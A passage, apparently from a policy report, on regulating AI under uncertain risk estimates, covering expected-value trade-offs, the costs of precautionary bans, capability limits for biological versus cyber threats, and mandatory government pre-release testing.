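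A government can often choose without a precise probability. Suppose installing updates gradually costs €2 million a year and would save €18 million if a faulty update appeared. It pays for itself if the chance of such an update is above about 11 percent a year. An expert who puts the chance at 20 percent and another who puts it at 60 percent can both support it.

The choice gets harder if the same €2 million could instead pay for backup staff who would save €100 million in a major cyberattack. The backup staff prevent more expected damage unless a faulty update is more than about five and a half times as likely as the attack. The government needs some idea of how the two probabilities compare, but it doesn't need to know either one. If the experts disagree about that comparison too, it has to choose on other grounds, such as protecting the families a delay would hurt most.

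### The costs of precaution

A government that forbids a system because its risks are uncertain also causes harm. Raman and colleagues would let regulators keep AI out of sensitive uses, such as health care and lending, when risk estimates are too uncertain. If regulators barred the housing agency's ranking system for this reason, another 50 urgent families a year would wait too long, although fewer second-language applicants would.

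Bans on abilities can have similar drawbacks. One of the researchers interviewed about red lines warned that setting them too early "could handicap beneficial development". A model capable enough in biology to help a terrorist may also help someone design a vaccine.

Raman and colleagues reply that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators should weigh benefits against risks below that level. They also oppose treating every detectable increase in ability as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for small increases. This limits the benefits lost to precaution, as long as regulators can tell which risks are intolerable.

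How strict a limit should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a strict limit would stop two more dangerous models than a loose one, but would also delay 25 more harmless models. The strict limit is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than 12.5 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. Almost everyone would accept that it does for a model that could help start a pandemic, but many would not for a model that might rank housing applications badly. In practice, regulators would also have to guess how many models of each kind the limit would stop.

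### What still needs an estimate

Banning a use comes closest to replacing a risk assessment. Once a law forbids social scoring, an agency only has to decide whether its system does social scoring, not how much harm it would cause. But governments will ban only the few uses that are clearly unacceptable. The housing agency's ranking system is not one of them, so its vendor would still have to judge the remaining risk under Article 9.

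With a limit on a model's abilities, assessors don't have to predict how many people will misuse the model. They still face the testing problems that affect companies' own thresholds, and someone still has to choose the limit. If governments chose it, no company could set its own limit just above what its latest model can do, which would be an improvement even if the government's limit were only a rough guess.

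Limits and resilience also suit different dangers. Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm limit at an earlier stage for biological and other weapons of mass destruction than for cyberattacks, because physical defences take longer and cost more than software patches. Adapting may be enough when defenders can respond quickly, but a government has more reason to forbid an AI capability before it knows how likely misuse is if defences would take too long to build.

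Microsoft supports legal limits, greater resilience, and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would need such tests to find out whether a model had crossed a limit, and the results could help them decide which defences to build first.
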